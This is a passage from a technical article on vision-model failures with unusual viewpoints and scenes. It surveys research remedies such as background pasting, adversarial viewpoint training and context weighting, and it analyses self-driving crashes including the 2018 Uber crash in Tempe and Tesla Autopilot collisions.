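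Training on more category-viewpoint combinations substantially improved scores on new combinations but somewhat reduced scores on familiar ones. The extra combinations might have helped just by including views closer to the test views. To check this, the researchers started with the closest viewpoints and added increasingly distant ones. Scores on the new combinations still rose, which Madan calls surprising in CBMM's video about the study, *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations* (2022). More images of the same combinations would probably not have raised these scores, because the researchers had chosen dataset sizes at which performance on new combinations had stopped improving.

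The researchers also compared two architectures. A shared network learned category and viewpoint using the same layers until near the end, while separate networks learned each one independently. The shared network did as well or slightly better on familiar combinations of category and viewpoint, but the separate networks did much better on new ones. They kept this advantage with an eighth as many neurons as the largest shared network, so size doesn't explain it. The researchers found the same difference in five convolutional designs, including Inception-v3 and DenseNet.

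To see how the networks generalised, the researchers measured individual neurons in the last convolutional layer. For a neuron that mainly distinguishes categories, they calculated

$$S=\frac{\hat a-\bar a}{\hat a+\bar a},\qquad I=1-(a_{\max}-a_{\min}),\qquad \Gamma=\sqrt{S\,I}$$

Here $\hat a$ is the neuron's average activity for the category it responds to most, and $\bar a$ is its average activity for the other categories. The values $a_{\max}$ and $a_{\min}$ are its highest and lowest activity across viewpoints of its preferred category. Selectivity $S$ is high if the neuron responds mainly to one category, and invariance $I$ is high if viewpoint makes little difference. The specialisation score $\Gamma$ combines $S$ and $I$.

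Suppose a neuron's activity averages 0.8 for Thunderbirds and 0.2 for other cars, and ranges from 0.7 to 1 across views of the Thunderbird. Its selectivity is 0.6, its invariance is 0.7 and its specialisation is about 0.65. A neuron that responds only to the front of a Thunderbird has a selectivity of 1 but an invariance of 0, so its specialisation is 0. The median specialisation score rose as networks saw more combinations, and it was higher in the separate networks. So networks that did better on new combinations had more neurons that behaved as if they detected a car from any angle, and fewer that behaved like stored views.

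### Missing data or architecture

The study suggests that missing data affects recognition of new combinations more than the choice of convolutional design does. Changing which combinations a network was trained on made a large difference, and the trend was the same across designs. Cooper and colleagues also found the same pattern of strong and weak orientations in ResNet-18, DenseNet, a vision transformer and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the brain.

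Sharing layers also had a large effect, but this may be due more to the task than to the design. A network that must predict the viewpoint has to preserve information about it, which conflicts with ignoring viewpoint when classifying the car. Ordinary classifiers only predict the object's category, like the separate category network, so this conflict can't explain their failures.

The rendered cars turned through only a quarter of a circle and never lay on their roofs. A network trained on photographs of some overturned vehicles may be able to recognise others overturned, but the study doesn't show what happens when the training photographs include no overturned vehicles. The combined score also makes it hard to judge naming alone, which didn't improve consistently with more combinations. The camera-search experiments found failures even after training had covered all viewpoints evenly, so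 diverse views don't prevent every error.

### Looking a second time

Quanta Magazine gives the example of a picture with a circle and a square, one red and one blue. After a brief glimpse, a person may not be sure which colour the square was, but on a second look they know to check only that. John Tsotsos, who worked on the elephant experiments, argues that networks fail on strange scenes because they can't take a second look like this. His explanation is an informed guess that the elephant experiments did not test. A network would also need to detect when a second look is necessary.

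People who saw turned objects only briefly scored low, which fits the single-pass account. CORnet-S tests that account more directly because its later layers process their own output repeatedly. It still did poorly at the same orientations as the one-pass networks, so repeated processing alone doesn't give a network 3D knowledge of objects. A network that could choose where to look again might do better.

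Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, tested whether VLMs can keep returning to a picture as they reason. Their benchmark, ActiveVision (July 2026), has 17 tasks with five pictures each. Some tasks involve counting things scattered across a picture, such as closed loops in a tangle of rope. Others involve following a path step by step or comparing shapes in different places. The researchers generated each puzzle with a program, so they knew the answer, then used an image generator to make it look like a photograph. They randomised positions and outlines so that no short description of the picture would contain the answer.

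GPT-5.5 scored highest of the six models, at 10.6% (9 of 85), but got nothing right on 11 of the 17 tasks. Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. Three people averaged 96.1% and took about half a minute per question. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to the maximum increased the cost per question almost a hundredfold, but accuracy rose only from 2.4% to 10.6%. With no reasoning, it scored no higher with the picture than without it.

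No ActiveVision task involves naming a familiar object in an unusual pose or scene, so GPT-5.5's score doesn't show how often the model would miss an elephant in a living room.

Even for its own tasks, the benchmark is weak evidence that models make errors because they don't look at the image a second time. When models had to list the points or regions along a path, they usually went wrong within the first one or two steps. If the only problem were the missing second look, they should start correctly and lose their place later. Early errors suggest that the encoded image may lack the necessary detail, or that the model can't extract it. If the detail is missing, returning to the same encoding won't help.

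Giving models access to the original picture through code helped much more than extra reasoning. Three coding agents, which could crop and measure the picture, scored between 24.7% and 50.6%. The best one used Fable 5, which answered only 3 questions correctly without tools and 43 with them. But the code did much of the measuring, so the gain didn't come only from a second look at the picture. The agents often failed to detect when their code had misread the picture.

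### How the accounts fit different models

Convolutional classifiers trained on ImageNet at least partly fit the shortcut, stored-views and tally accounts. They lose accuracy when the background changes, recognise some new views much better than others, and often give an object the same label after researchers scramble it. A pure tally account is too simple, though, because these networks can learn how parts fit together over moderate distances. They process each image in a single pass, but nobody has shown that this causes most of their errors.

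The tally account is clearly wrong for DINOv2, SigLIP and the best EVA-CLIP models, because they could not get their high Configural Shape Scores without using the arrangement of parts. It fits the ordinary ViT-B/16 better. It is less clear whether large transformers rely on stored views. The transformer that Cooper and colleagues tested did poorly at the same orientations as the convolutional networks, but it had learned from rendered images of only 50 objects.

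Models trained on captioned images still rely on shortcuts. They lose accuracy in mismatched scenes and can mislabel an object with a word written beside it. Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2020 that larger datasets don't remove shortcuts, and these results support that claim.

Object detectors also depend on surroundings, but feature interference shows that they don't simply add up independent features. If they did, pasting an elephant into an image couldn't change the contribution of patches it doesn't touch. No one has yet tested whether a second look at the image would correct these errors.

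For VLMs that generate text, the shortcut account has the most support. They tend to report objects that suit the scene and give the usual number of legs. The stored-views account is doubtful for the best of these models, because Gemini 1.5 Flash was almost as accurate as people on turned objects, though it may have seen those objects in training. The single-pass account is only partly true of these models, because the image encoder usually runs once but the language model can attend to the encoder's output again each time it generates a word. On ActiveVision, the models seemed to gain little from doing so.

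### Different representations with the same errors

Suppose a classifier recognises an upright bus but not a bus on its side. It may have stored only upright views. It may count local details such as upright window frames, which look different after a quarter turn. Or it may have a full structural description that includes "windows above wheels", which is no longer true when the bus is on its side. A classifier of any of these kinds would fail on the same photograph, but only the one with the structural description represents the bus as an arrangement of 3D parts.

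More tests can narrow the possibilities. If the classifier rejects a bus with its parts scrambled, it isn't using a pure tally of parts. But a large enough collection of stored views can give the same answers as a 3D description on any finite set of test pictures, so correct answers alone can't show which one a network uses. Geirhos and colleagues recommend not crediting a network with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its score. A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the network lacks the relevant information. The small VLM that reported four legs on five-legged animals had internal activity that distinguished those animals from four-legged ones.

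A neuron may respond to a car from every angle without the network using it to name the car. Madan and colleagues describe their evidence about neurons as correlational. A stronger test would be to switch off the specialised neurons and check whether the network then fails on new combinations of object and viewpoint.

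## Ways to reduce or flag the errors

Any remedy that makes a model rely less on context risks new errors in ordinary scenes. A model that ignored an object's surroundings would no longer miss a cow because it stood on a beach, but it also could not use a pasture as a clue to recognise a cow half hidden by a hedge.

### What ignoring the scene costs

Ignoring the scene can prevent some errors but cause others. In the odds example, a model answered "boat" for a cow on a beach, and one that ignored the scene would have answered "cow". But suppose the visible part of the cow behind the hedge looks more like a horse, by 2 to 1, while the pasture favours "cow" over "horse" by 50 to 1. A model that uses both has odds of 25 to 1 for "cow", while one that ignores the scene answers "horse".

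Whether ignoring context reduces total errors depends on how common odd scenes are. Suppose a test has 900 ordinary pictures and 100 odd ones. A model that uses context gets 90% of the ordinary pictures and 50% of the odd ones right, or 860 in total. A version that ignores context gets 85% and 80% right, or 845, because it gains 30 odd pictures but loses 45 ordinary ones. They would tie if one picture in seven were odd. Below that share, ignoring context only makes sense if errors in odd scenes do more harm than errors in ordinary ones.

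CRTNet was an attempt to ignore the scene only when the object is clear, but misleading scenes still lowered its accuracy.

### Training on recombined pictures

Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025), in *ForAug*, weaken the link between object and background by changing the training pictures:

1. One program outlines the object in each training photograph, and another erases it and fills the gap with plausible background.
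2. Six existing classifiers check the results. The method prefers outlines where the cut-out object supports the right label and the emptied background doesn't.
3. During training, the program pastes each object onto a randomly chosen background, at a random position and a new size, and softens the edges.
4. It mixes in unaltered photographs, more of them as training goes on.

With this method, a small vision transformer, ViT-S, classified 81.4% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 79.1% without pasting. Simply pasting objects onto other training photographs gave only 31.3%. Those photographs still contained their own objects, so the label described only part of the picture. In successive improvements to the method, using emptied backgrounds added 25.7 percentage points and mixing in unaltered photographs added 12.5.

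The benefit of pasting depends on the rest of the training. Researchers routinely use augmentation, which adds altered copies of pictures, such as flipped or recoloured ones. With only basic augmentation, pasting raised the accuracy of the medium-sized ViT-B from 69.5% to 75.5%. With a much stronger standard recipe, accuracy was 81.9% with or without pasting. Larger transformers gained more, and ResNet-50 gained only half a point.

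Training with pasted objects also narrowed the accuracy gap between usual and unusual backgrounds for all the transformers tested. They improved on ForAug's own pictures, ImageNet-9, and CounterAnimal, which compares accuracy on animals shown against common and uncommon backgrounds. ForAug and ImageNet-9 both use pasted objects, so those tests resemble the training.

Tests on other kinds of image are better evidence of a wider benefit. With moderate augmentation, pasting improved ViT-B by 16.0 points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because a classifier got them wrong, and by 10.3 points on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other depictions. With the stronger augmentation recipe, the gain on ImageNet-R was only 2.0 points, and the small transformer got slightly worse on several tests. Pasting therefore seems to provide some of the same benefits as other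 augmentation. It also can't show a model an object from a new angle, such as a bus from below, because the objects keep the poses they had in the original photographs.

In experiments on a smaller version of ImageNet, Nauen and colleagues got the highest accuracy by pasting objects onto random backgrounds from all classes rather than onto suitable ones, even though many of the combinations were implausible. Preparing ImageNet for pasting takes about twice as much computing as training one ViT-B, but researchers can reuse the results, and the pasting adds about 1% to training time.

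An image generator can instead make counterfactual training pictures, which show an object with one thing changed, such as the setting. A method called AGA generates backgrounds from text prompts and pastes real objects onto them. Nauen and colleagues compared it with ForAug on ten ImageNet classes. ViT-S scored 78.9% with a standard augmentation method, 80.5% with AGA and 80.9% with ForAug, but this last difference is smaller than the variation between AGA's training runs. For ResNet-50, the scores were 90.2%, 89.8% and 91.7%. AGA needed about 100 hours of processing on a high-end graphics chip, compared with 2.5 for ForAug. The comparison tested accuracy on ordinary photographs, so it doesn't show whether generated backgrounds help more in odd scenes.

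### Training on difficult viewpoints

Adversarial training repeatedly finds inputs that a model gets wrong and trains the model on them. Ruan applies this to viewpoints:

$$\min_W\sum_i\max_{p_i}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{v\sim p_i}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_W(R_i(v)),y_i)\big]+\lambda H(p_i)\Big)$$

Here $R_i(v)$ is a picture of object $i$ from viewpoint $v$, $y_i$ is the object's label, and $W$ is the classifier's weights. The inner step searches for a distribution of viewpoints, $p_i$, on which the classifier's loss is high. The entropy term $H$ favors a wide spread of viewpoints, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. The outer step adjusts $W$ to lower the loss. Training also includes ordinary photographs.

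The search uses several bell-shaped clusters of viewpoints, whereas ViewFool used one. Ruan found that training against a single cluster could make the classifier robust to that search without making it more robust in general. Objects in the same class can share clusters, since a viewpoint that makes one chair hard to recognise often makes others hard to recognise too. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), a second paper on the method, also reports gains for several kinds of classifier.

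When Alcorn and colleagues retrained AlexNet on poses that had caused errors, it improved greatly on the 30 training objects but only slightly on new ones. Ruan reports significant gains on unseen objects. One likely reason for the difference is that Ruan's training set is more varied, with 1,000 synthetic objects from 100 classes, or about ten per class. A network can memorise a single upside-down fire engine, but it is more likely to learn what fire engines have in common if it sees ten different ones.

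Ruan also presents ImageNet-V+, a test set of nearly 100,000 images from viewpoints that this search found. A classifier trained against the same search could do well on ImageNet-V+ and still fail on a photograph of an overturned bus in a ditch. The method also takes a lot of preparation, because each training object needs pictures from many sides and its own neural radiance field.

### Separating an object from its usual companions

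The COCO-Stuff training set has about 2,200 photographs of skis with a person and only 29 of skis without one. Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, measured how strongly a classifier depends on such a companion. For an object $b$ and a possible companion $z$:

$$\text{bias}(b,z)=\frac{\text{average score for }b\text{ in pictures with }z}{\text{average score for }b\text{ in pictures without }z}$$

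If skis score 0.6 on average with a person and 0.1 without one, the bias is 6. The researchers picked the 20 objects with the highest bias and tried two ways of reducing it.

One method uses class activation maps, which show the areas of a picture that raise a label's score. If the maps for "skis" and "person" overlap, the classifier may be using the person to recognise the skis. Training therefore penalises overlap, and a second term in the loss keeps each map close to where it was before so that it doesn't drift away from the object.

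The second splits the list of numbers that the classifier uses to choose its labels into two halves, $x_o$ and $x_s$, each with its own weights:

$$\hat y=W_o^{\top}x_o+W_s^{\top}x_s$$

When skis appear without a person, training replaces $x_s$, the second half of the features, with a recent average and adjusts only $W_o$, the weights for the first half. This forces the first half to learn what skis themselves look like. These rare pictures also count more during training. When skis appear with a person, training uses both halves, so the classifier can still learn from context. After training, the classifier uses both halves for every picture.

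Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, independently rebuilt the experiments. The table shows mAP in percent, with the original result first and the repeat second. Neither team trained on UnRel, a separate set of photographs of unusual combinations, such as a dog riding a bike.

| Training method | Without companion | With companion | UnRel |
|---|---|---|---|
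| Ordinary | 24.5 / 23.9 | 66.2 / 65.0 | 42.0 / 43.0 |
| Overlap penalty | 26.4 / 26.9 | 64.9 / 64.2 | 45.3 / 46.8 |
| Split features | 28.8 / 28.1 | 66.0 / 64.8 | 52.1 / 49.9 |
| Ten times the weight on pictures without companions | 30.4 / 28.5 | 60.8 / 60.0 | – / 44.4 |

Extra weight alone helped with objects that appeared without their companions but lowered scores by 5 points or more when the companions were present. Splitting the features gave a similar gain with almost no such drop. It also helped on UnRel, whose images differ in kind from the training photographs, but this result covers only skateboards, cars and buses.

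The columns aren't directly comparable, because average precision depends on how rare an object is. In the test for skis, 9 of 39,520 pictures showed skis without a person, while 984 of 40,495 showed them with one. Ranking the pictures at random would score about 0.02% in the first case and 2.4% in the second. Missing context therefore explains only part of the large gap between the first two columns.

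The benefit didn't extend to every dataset. On a test of animal attributes, such as spots, Singh and colleagues reported that splitting the features raised the score for images where an attribute appeared without its usual companion from 19.4 to 20.8. When Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment, the score fell from 19.5 to 19.2.

A more recent method changes how vision transformers use attention. Trivedy, Almalki and Latecki (2025), in *Learning Object Focused Attention*, add a penalty when a patch on an object collects information from elsewhere in the picture. If an object covers $k$ patches, training encourages each of them to give a share of $1/k$ of its attention to every patch in the object and none to the rest. The total loss is

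$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attention}}$$

where $\alpha$, set to 0.7, controls the strength of the penalty. Training needs masks that show which pixels belong to each class of object, but the finished model doesn't.

To test the method, the researchers used an image generator to replace the backgrounds of COCO photographs with an ocean, desert, forest, meadow or beach. The new backgrounds lowered the mAP of one ViT-Base model by 9.3 points after ordinary training and by 2.2 points after training with the penalty. The penalty didn't lower scores on unaltered photographs. But the objects were as visible as before, so the test doesn't show how the penalty affects recognition of objects that are hard to identify without context.

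The penalty also made the model more sensitive to arrangement. When Trivedy and colleagues cut pictures into squares and shuffled them, the ordinary transformer's score hardly fell, but the new model's score fell considerably. A lower score is desirable if the shuffled objects are no longer recognisable, but it doesn't show that the model has learned the correct arrangement. The anagram test would be a better measure of that, and models trained on captioned images or with DINOv2's label-free method already do well on it.

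### Letting the user limit the weight of context

A CompositionalNet recognises an object from its parts and their positions. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Object Detection under Occlusion with Context-Aware CompositionalNets*, extended this design to give the user control over context. At each position $p$ in a picture, a convolutional network produces a list of numbers, $f_p$, that describes what is there. One model gives the probability of $f_p$ if the position belongs to the object, and another gives its probability if it belongs to the usual surroundings. The detector mixes them:

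$$P(f_p)=\omega\,P(f_p\mid\text{context})+(1-\omega)\,P(f_p\mid\text{object})$$

The user sets $\omega$ before running the detector. Suppose a patch of blue sky has a value of 0.8 under the context model for "aeroplane" and 0.1 under the object model. With $\omega$ at 0.5, as in the original CompositionalNet, the mixture is 0.45. Lowering $\omega$ to 0.2 reduces the mixture to 0.24, and lowering it to 0 reduces the mixture to 0.1, so the sky contributes less to the label "aeroplane".

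This matters most when something hides part of the object. A mostly hidden aeroplane gets a low score, so the detector needs a low threshold to find it, but it may then also report an aeroplane in an empty patch of sky. Adding a model of things that block the view helps. If a tree hides the middle of a bus, the detector can treat that area as hidden instead of counting it as evidence against a bus. *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) attributes the robustness of these networks to their ability to roughly locate obstructions and focus on the visible parts.

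The table shows average precision in percent on COCO photographs of partly hidden vehicles.

| Detector | Least hidden | Middle level | Most hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, trained with hidden objects | 85.1 | 66.0 | 45.6 |
| CompositionalNet, $\omega=0.2$ | 88.7 | 77.8 | 59.6 |
| CompositionalNet, $\omega=0$ | 91.8 | 76.2 | 54.4 |

Ignoring context worked best for the least hidden vehicles, but using some context added 5 points for the most hidden ones. The example of the cow behind the hedge shows the same trade-off. No single $\omega$ was best for every picture, and the detector can't adjust $\omega$ itself.

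The CompositionalNets had trained on unobstructed vehicles from another collection, so their advantage extended to a different kind of image. But the test covered only six kinds of vehicle at a similar size and didn't put them in unexpected scenes, so it doesn't show whether a lower $\omega$ would help a detector find a bus in a living room. The best CompositionalNet also did worse than Faster R-CNN on fully visible vehicles, scoring 94.0 against 98.0 in a separate test with artificial obstructions.

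VLMs have no setting like $\omega$. Fine-tuning one on ORIC's surprising scenes mainly stopped it from reporting absent objects and barely helped it detect surprising objects that were present.

### Refusing to answer

A system can decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. The simplest rule is to give a label only if its probability is at least some threshold $\tau$. Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 100 pictures right, and a threshold keeps 60 of the right answers and 5 of the wrong ones. Accuracy on the answered pictures rises to 92%, but the system discards 20 correct answers.

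A confidence threshold works only if wrong answers score lower than right ones. In the experiments by Alcorn and colleagues, wrong answers usually did score lower, but many still scored above 0.7, well above the typical right answer, so a threshold of 0.7 would have accepted these errors and rejected most of the correct answers.

Other methods try to detect unfamiliar inputs. Out-of-distribution detection scores each image by how much it differs from the training data and rejects those above a limit. Open-set recognition names objects of the kinds a model has learned and rejects all others. In 2020, Dhamija, Günther and colleagues showed in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* how object detectors fail at this. They trained Faster R-CNN on 20 classes that did not include elephants, clocks, scissors or wrenches. On pictures containing such objects, it reported a cow with a score of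 0.96 and a horse with a score of 0.93, so even a threshold of 0.9 would not have removed these errors.

Faster R-CNN has a "background" class for everything it should ignore, but training can include only a few of the countless things that belong there. It is also hard to use this class to reject objects, because it often gets a higher probability than the correct label even for kinds of objects the detector was trained on. Standard evaluation therefore considers each object's score separately. YOLO detectors estimate whether a region contains any known object, but Dhamija and colleagues found that this estimate was also high for many unknown objects.

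Recognizing that an object belongs to an unknown class is different from recognizing a known object in an unfamiliar view. A detector trained on only 20 classes, including cows, horses and buses, should not give an elephant any of those labels, but it should still call an overturned bus a bus. A rule that rejects whatever looks unfamiliar may correctly reject the elephant but will also tend to reject the bus. Reporting an "unidentified object" would at least preserve the information that something is there.

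Some newer detectors accept any object name, so they don't have to label an elephant as one of 20 preset classes. They still need to reject names of objects that aren't in the image. In the ORIC tests of 2025, one such detector often reported absent objects that suited the scene.

### Checking a label against its scene

A context-consistency check compares each label with the rest of the picture and flags very unlikely combinations, such as an elephant in a living room. This could catch a wrong label or an object pasted in by an attacker. But a system that automatically rejects everything the check flags will also reject correct labels when an object really is in an unusual place.

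A check that rejects objects in unexpected scenes can reduce the total number of errors while preventing the detector from ever reporting those objects there. Suppose a detector processes a million street pictures, ten of which contain an elephant. It finds nine of them and reports 90 elephants that aren't there, so it makes 91 errors. Rejecting every elephant report removes the 90 false ones and the nine correct ones, which leaves ten errors, all of them missed elephants.

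A check that uses only the label and the scene gives the same score to a real elephant and a false detection of one in the same street, so changing the threshold can't separate them. That requires evidence from the object itself, such as a closer view or the output of a classifier given only the cropped object.

A model like CRTNet, which classifies an object with and without its context, could flag an image for another check when the two answers differ greatly, without changing the label. This could help with a real cow on a beach, but it wouldn't reveal that a cow had been pasted in, because a crop of a pasted cow also looks like a cow. Detecting that would require other evidence, such as mismatched lighting or edges.

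Flagging unlikely objects for a person to review avoids losing the real ones, but in the street example, someone would have to check 99 reports to keep nine real elephants.

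## Failures in vehicles, medicine and military trials

An automated driving system has to act on its own output, because a person can't review a flagged object that the car will reach in two seconds. The system detects an object, classifies it (as a "vehicle" or "pedestrian", for example), predicts where it will go next, and plans whether to steer, brake or carry on. An error at any of these four stages can cause a crash, and many systems also use radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, so a crash isn't necessarily caused by a failure to recognise a camera image.

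| Crash | What was unusual | Stage that failed | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, Williston, Florida, 2016 | Trailer crossing the road side-on | Probably detection | Official investigation, but no images of the crash |
| Uber test car, Tempe, Arizona, 2018 | Woman pushing a bicycle across a road, away from a crossing | Classification, motion prediction and planning | Official investigation with detailed sensor data |
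| Tesla, Delray Beach, Florida, 2019 | Trailer crossing the road side-on | Detection and tracking | Official investigation, with Tesla's account of the sensors |
| Tesla, Taiwan, 2020 | Truck lying across a motorway | Unknown | News reports and video |
| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | Articulated bus whose rear section hid its front | Motion prediction | Cruise's recall report |
| Waymo, Phoenix, Arizona, 2023 | Pickup truck towed backwards at an angle | Motion prediction | Waymo's recall report |

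### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe. The car, a Volvo XC90 running Uber's experimental driving software, was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h) with an operator in the driver's seat.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead. The system tracked her until the crash but never labelled her a pedestrian.

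| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
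| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its way |

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, none of the predicted paths put her in front of the car.

### Why the label mattered after detection

A self-driving car can avoid an object without identifying it, as long as it can predict where the object is going. Uber's system made this prediction from the object's earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its label. The system usually assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other" and treated it as stationary. It considered such an object a possible obstacle only if the object was already directly in the car's path.

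Whenever the label changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions. The simplest way to predict motion shows why this matters. If an object is at distance $x(t)$ from the car's path now and was at $x(t-\Delta)$ a moment ago, its expected distance after a further time $\tau$ is

$$\hat x(t+\tau)=x(t)+\tau\,\frac{x(t)-x(t-\Delta)}{\Delta}$$

Suppose a woman is 5 metres to the left of the car's path and was 5.7 metres away half a second earlier. She is approaching at 1.4 metres per second, so she will reach the car's path in about 3.6 seconds. Without the earlier position, her speed can't be calculated. A system that then treats her as stationary will predict that she stays 5 metres away. Uber's method was more complicated than this calculation, but it had the same problem each time its label changed from "vehicle" to "other" or from "other" to "bicycle".

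Even if the system had kept her earlier positions, it might still have predicted her path incorrectly. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it had kept the label "vehicle" long enough to use some history, yet it predicted that she would travel along the left lane. It made the same error with the label "bicycle" at 2.5 seconds. Both times, it predicted the wrong direction because it assumed a goal based on the wrong label.

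Labelling the pedestrian correctly would have helped only to some extent, because the system did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still have used her speed and direction to predict that she would cross, but only if it had kept detecting her and labelling her a pedestrian.

The NTSB attributes both the missing label and the wrong paths to her crossing where there was no crosswalk, which the design did not allow for. This resembles the cow on the beach, where an unexpected location makes the right label less likely. But the bicycle beside her may also have affected the label, and the recorded labels aren't enough to separate the two effects.

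Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered pedestrians outside crosswalks. The system's design did not account for this common situation.

### Too late to brake gently

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the woman. By 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and it recognised an emergency. Uber had programmed it to wait one second in emergencies while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, because the company was concerned about sudden braking for false alarms. The system did not alert the operator when this wait began.

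After the wait, the system was supposed to brake fully only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

The limits on braking made this worse. The system could not decelerate by more than 7 m/s² or increase its deceleration by more than 5 m/s² each second, so reaching full braking took 1.4 seconds. Even without the wait, braking within these limits from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the collision speed only to about 35 mph, by a rough calculation.

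From 45 mph, the same limits give a stopping distance of about 42 metres, which the car would normally cover in just over two seconds. The system labelled her a bicycle in the left lane 2.5 seconds before impact, so the car would have had just enough time to stop if it had predicted her path correctly, even with the wrong label.

Harder braking could have helped even later. The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements and found its system would have avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. In those 17, slowing the car gave her time to walk out of its way. However, Volvo ran the simulation itself and assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

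Uber later changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake in an emergency without waiting. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a September 2018 version labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The new version both labelled her correctly and predicted her path differently, so the simulation doesn't show how much either change would have helped by itself.

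### What caused the Tempe crash

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's distraction by her phone. She looked away from the road for about five of the last six seconds before the crash, while a television show was streaming on her account. The investigators found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They also listed Uber's poor safety culture, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

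The sequence of labels and predictions is very well established because it comes from data recorded during the crash. It is less useful as evidence about image classifiers, because the labels in the timeline came from radar and lidar. The woman became visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before impact, although the street was easier to see at night than the video suggests. The crash shows how a changing label can disrupt the rest of a driving system, but not that a camera-based classifier failed because a person with a bicycle is an unusual image.

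### Trailers that crossed the road

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S travelling at 74 mph hit a semitrailer that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was controlling the speed and steering, but the driver was still responsible for watching the road.

The NTSB found no sign in the car's data that it had detected the truck as either a moving or a stationary object. The car did not brake or warn the driver. The failure therefore seems to have happened at detection, an earlier stage than in the Tempe crash.

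A failure to classify the object as a vehicle would not necessarily have prevented braking on its own, because the car could still brake if both the camera and the radar detected the object. Investigators recovered no camera images of the crash, so they could not determine what the camera had recorded or why the system didn't respond.

The system's collision warning and emergency braking were also designed for vehicles ahead in the same lane, which a car normally sees from behind, not for vehicles crossing its path. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) tested the Tesla and another manufacturer's car on a track. Neither responded effectively to vehicles crossing in front of it, although the Tesla avoided most rear-end collisions. This suggests that the system could have missed the trailer even if it had looked ordinary.

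NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) summarizes and closes a defect investigation covering 43,781 Teslas. The agency found no defect because the systems had performed as designed. However, a system can perform as designed and still miss a truck that its designers never expected it to detect.

A very similar crash killed the driver of a Tesla Model 3 in Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019. The car was travelling at 69 mph on Autopilot just before dawn when a truck pulled across the road at about 11 mph. In the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, Tesla says that its vision system did not consistently detect and track the truck, and that the camera and radar detections never matched, which was required for emergency braking.

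Tesla also told investigators that complex or unusual vehicle shapes could delay or prevent the system from classifying a vehicle as a threat. This may be related to the laboratory results on unfamiliar views. But Tesla described it as a general limitation, and the system was not designed to brake for crossing traffic. The evidence doesn't show whether the truck's shape, the dim light or something else caused the intermittent detection.

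Security staff at the farm the truck was leaving estimated that 100 large commercial vehicles entered or left each day, so a truck crossing that road was not unusual. The manual said Autopilot was for limited-access highways without cross traffic, but the software allowed drivers to use it elsewhere. The NTSB named the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention as the probable cause, and Autopilot's design and Tesla's failure to restrict its use as contributing factors.

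### The overturned truck in Taiwan

The crash most similar to the laboratory pose experiments is also the least well documented. Early on 1 June 2020, a delivery truck overturned on National Highway 1 in Taiwan and a Tesla Model 3 then drove into it, according to Taiwan News' *Video shows Tesla on autopilot slam into truck on Taiwan highway* (2020). Neither driver was hurt. Traffic video showed the white truck lying across the road and another vehicle slowing and driving around it, according to Fox News' *Tesla smashes into overturned truck while on Autopilot, report says* (2020).

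The Tesla driver told police that the car was on Autopilot at about 110 km/h and that he braked as soon as he saw the truck, according to Taiwan English News' *Tesla on autopilot crashes into overturned truck*. Gizmodo's *Tesla model 3 drives straight into overturned truck* (2020) infers from the video that Autopilot did not detect the truck. This is plausible because the video seems to show only one attempt at braking, just before impact, and the driver may have made it.

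Video from outside the car can't show what its sensors detected. The system may have missed the truck, detected it but discarded it as part of the surroundings, or recognised it too late. The only evidence that Autopilot was on is the driver's statement.

Another explanation is that the truck was stationary. The NTSB discusses several Autopilot crashes, including one in January 2018 in which a car hit a stationary fire truck in Culver City, California. A fire truck parked upright is in a normal pose, so a system that hits one might also have hit the truck in Taiwan had it been upright. Showing that the unusual pose mattered would require the car's sensor data or a test with the same truck in both positions.

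### Errors in predicting motion

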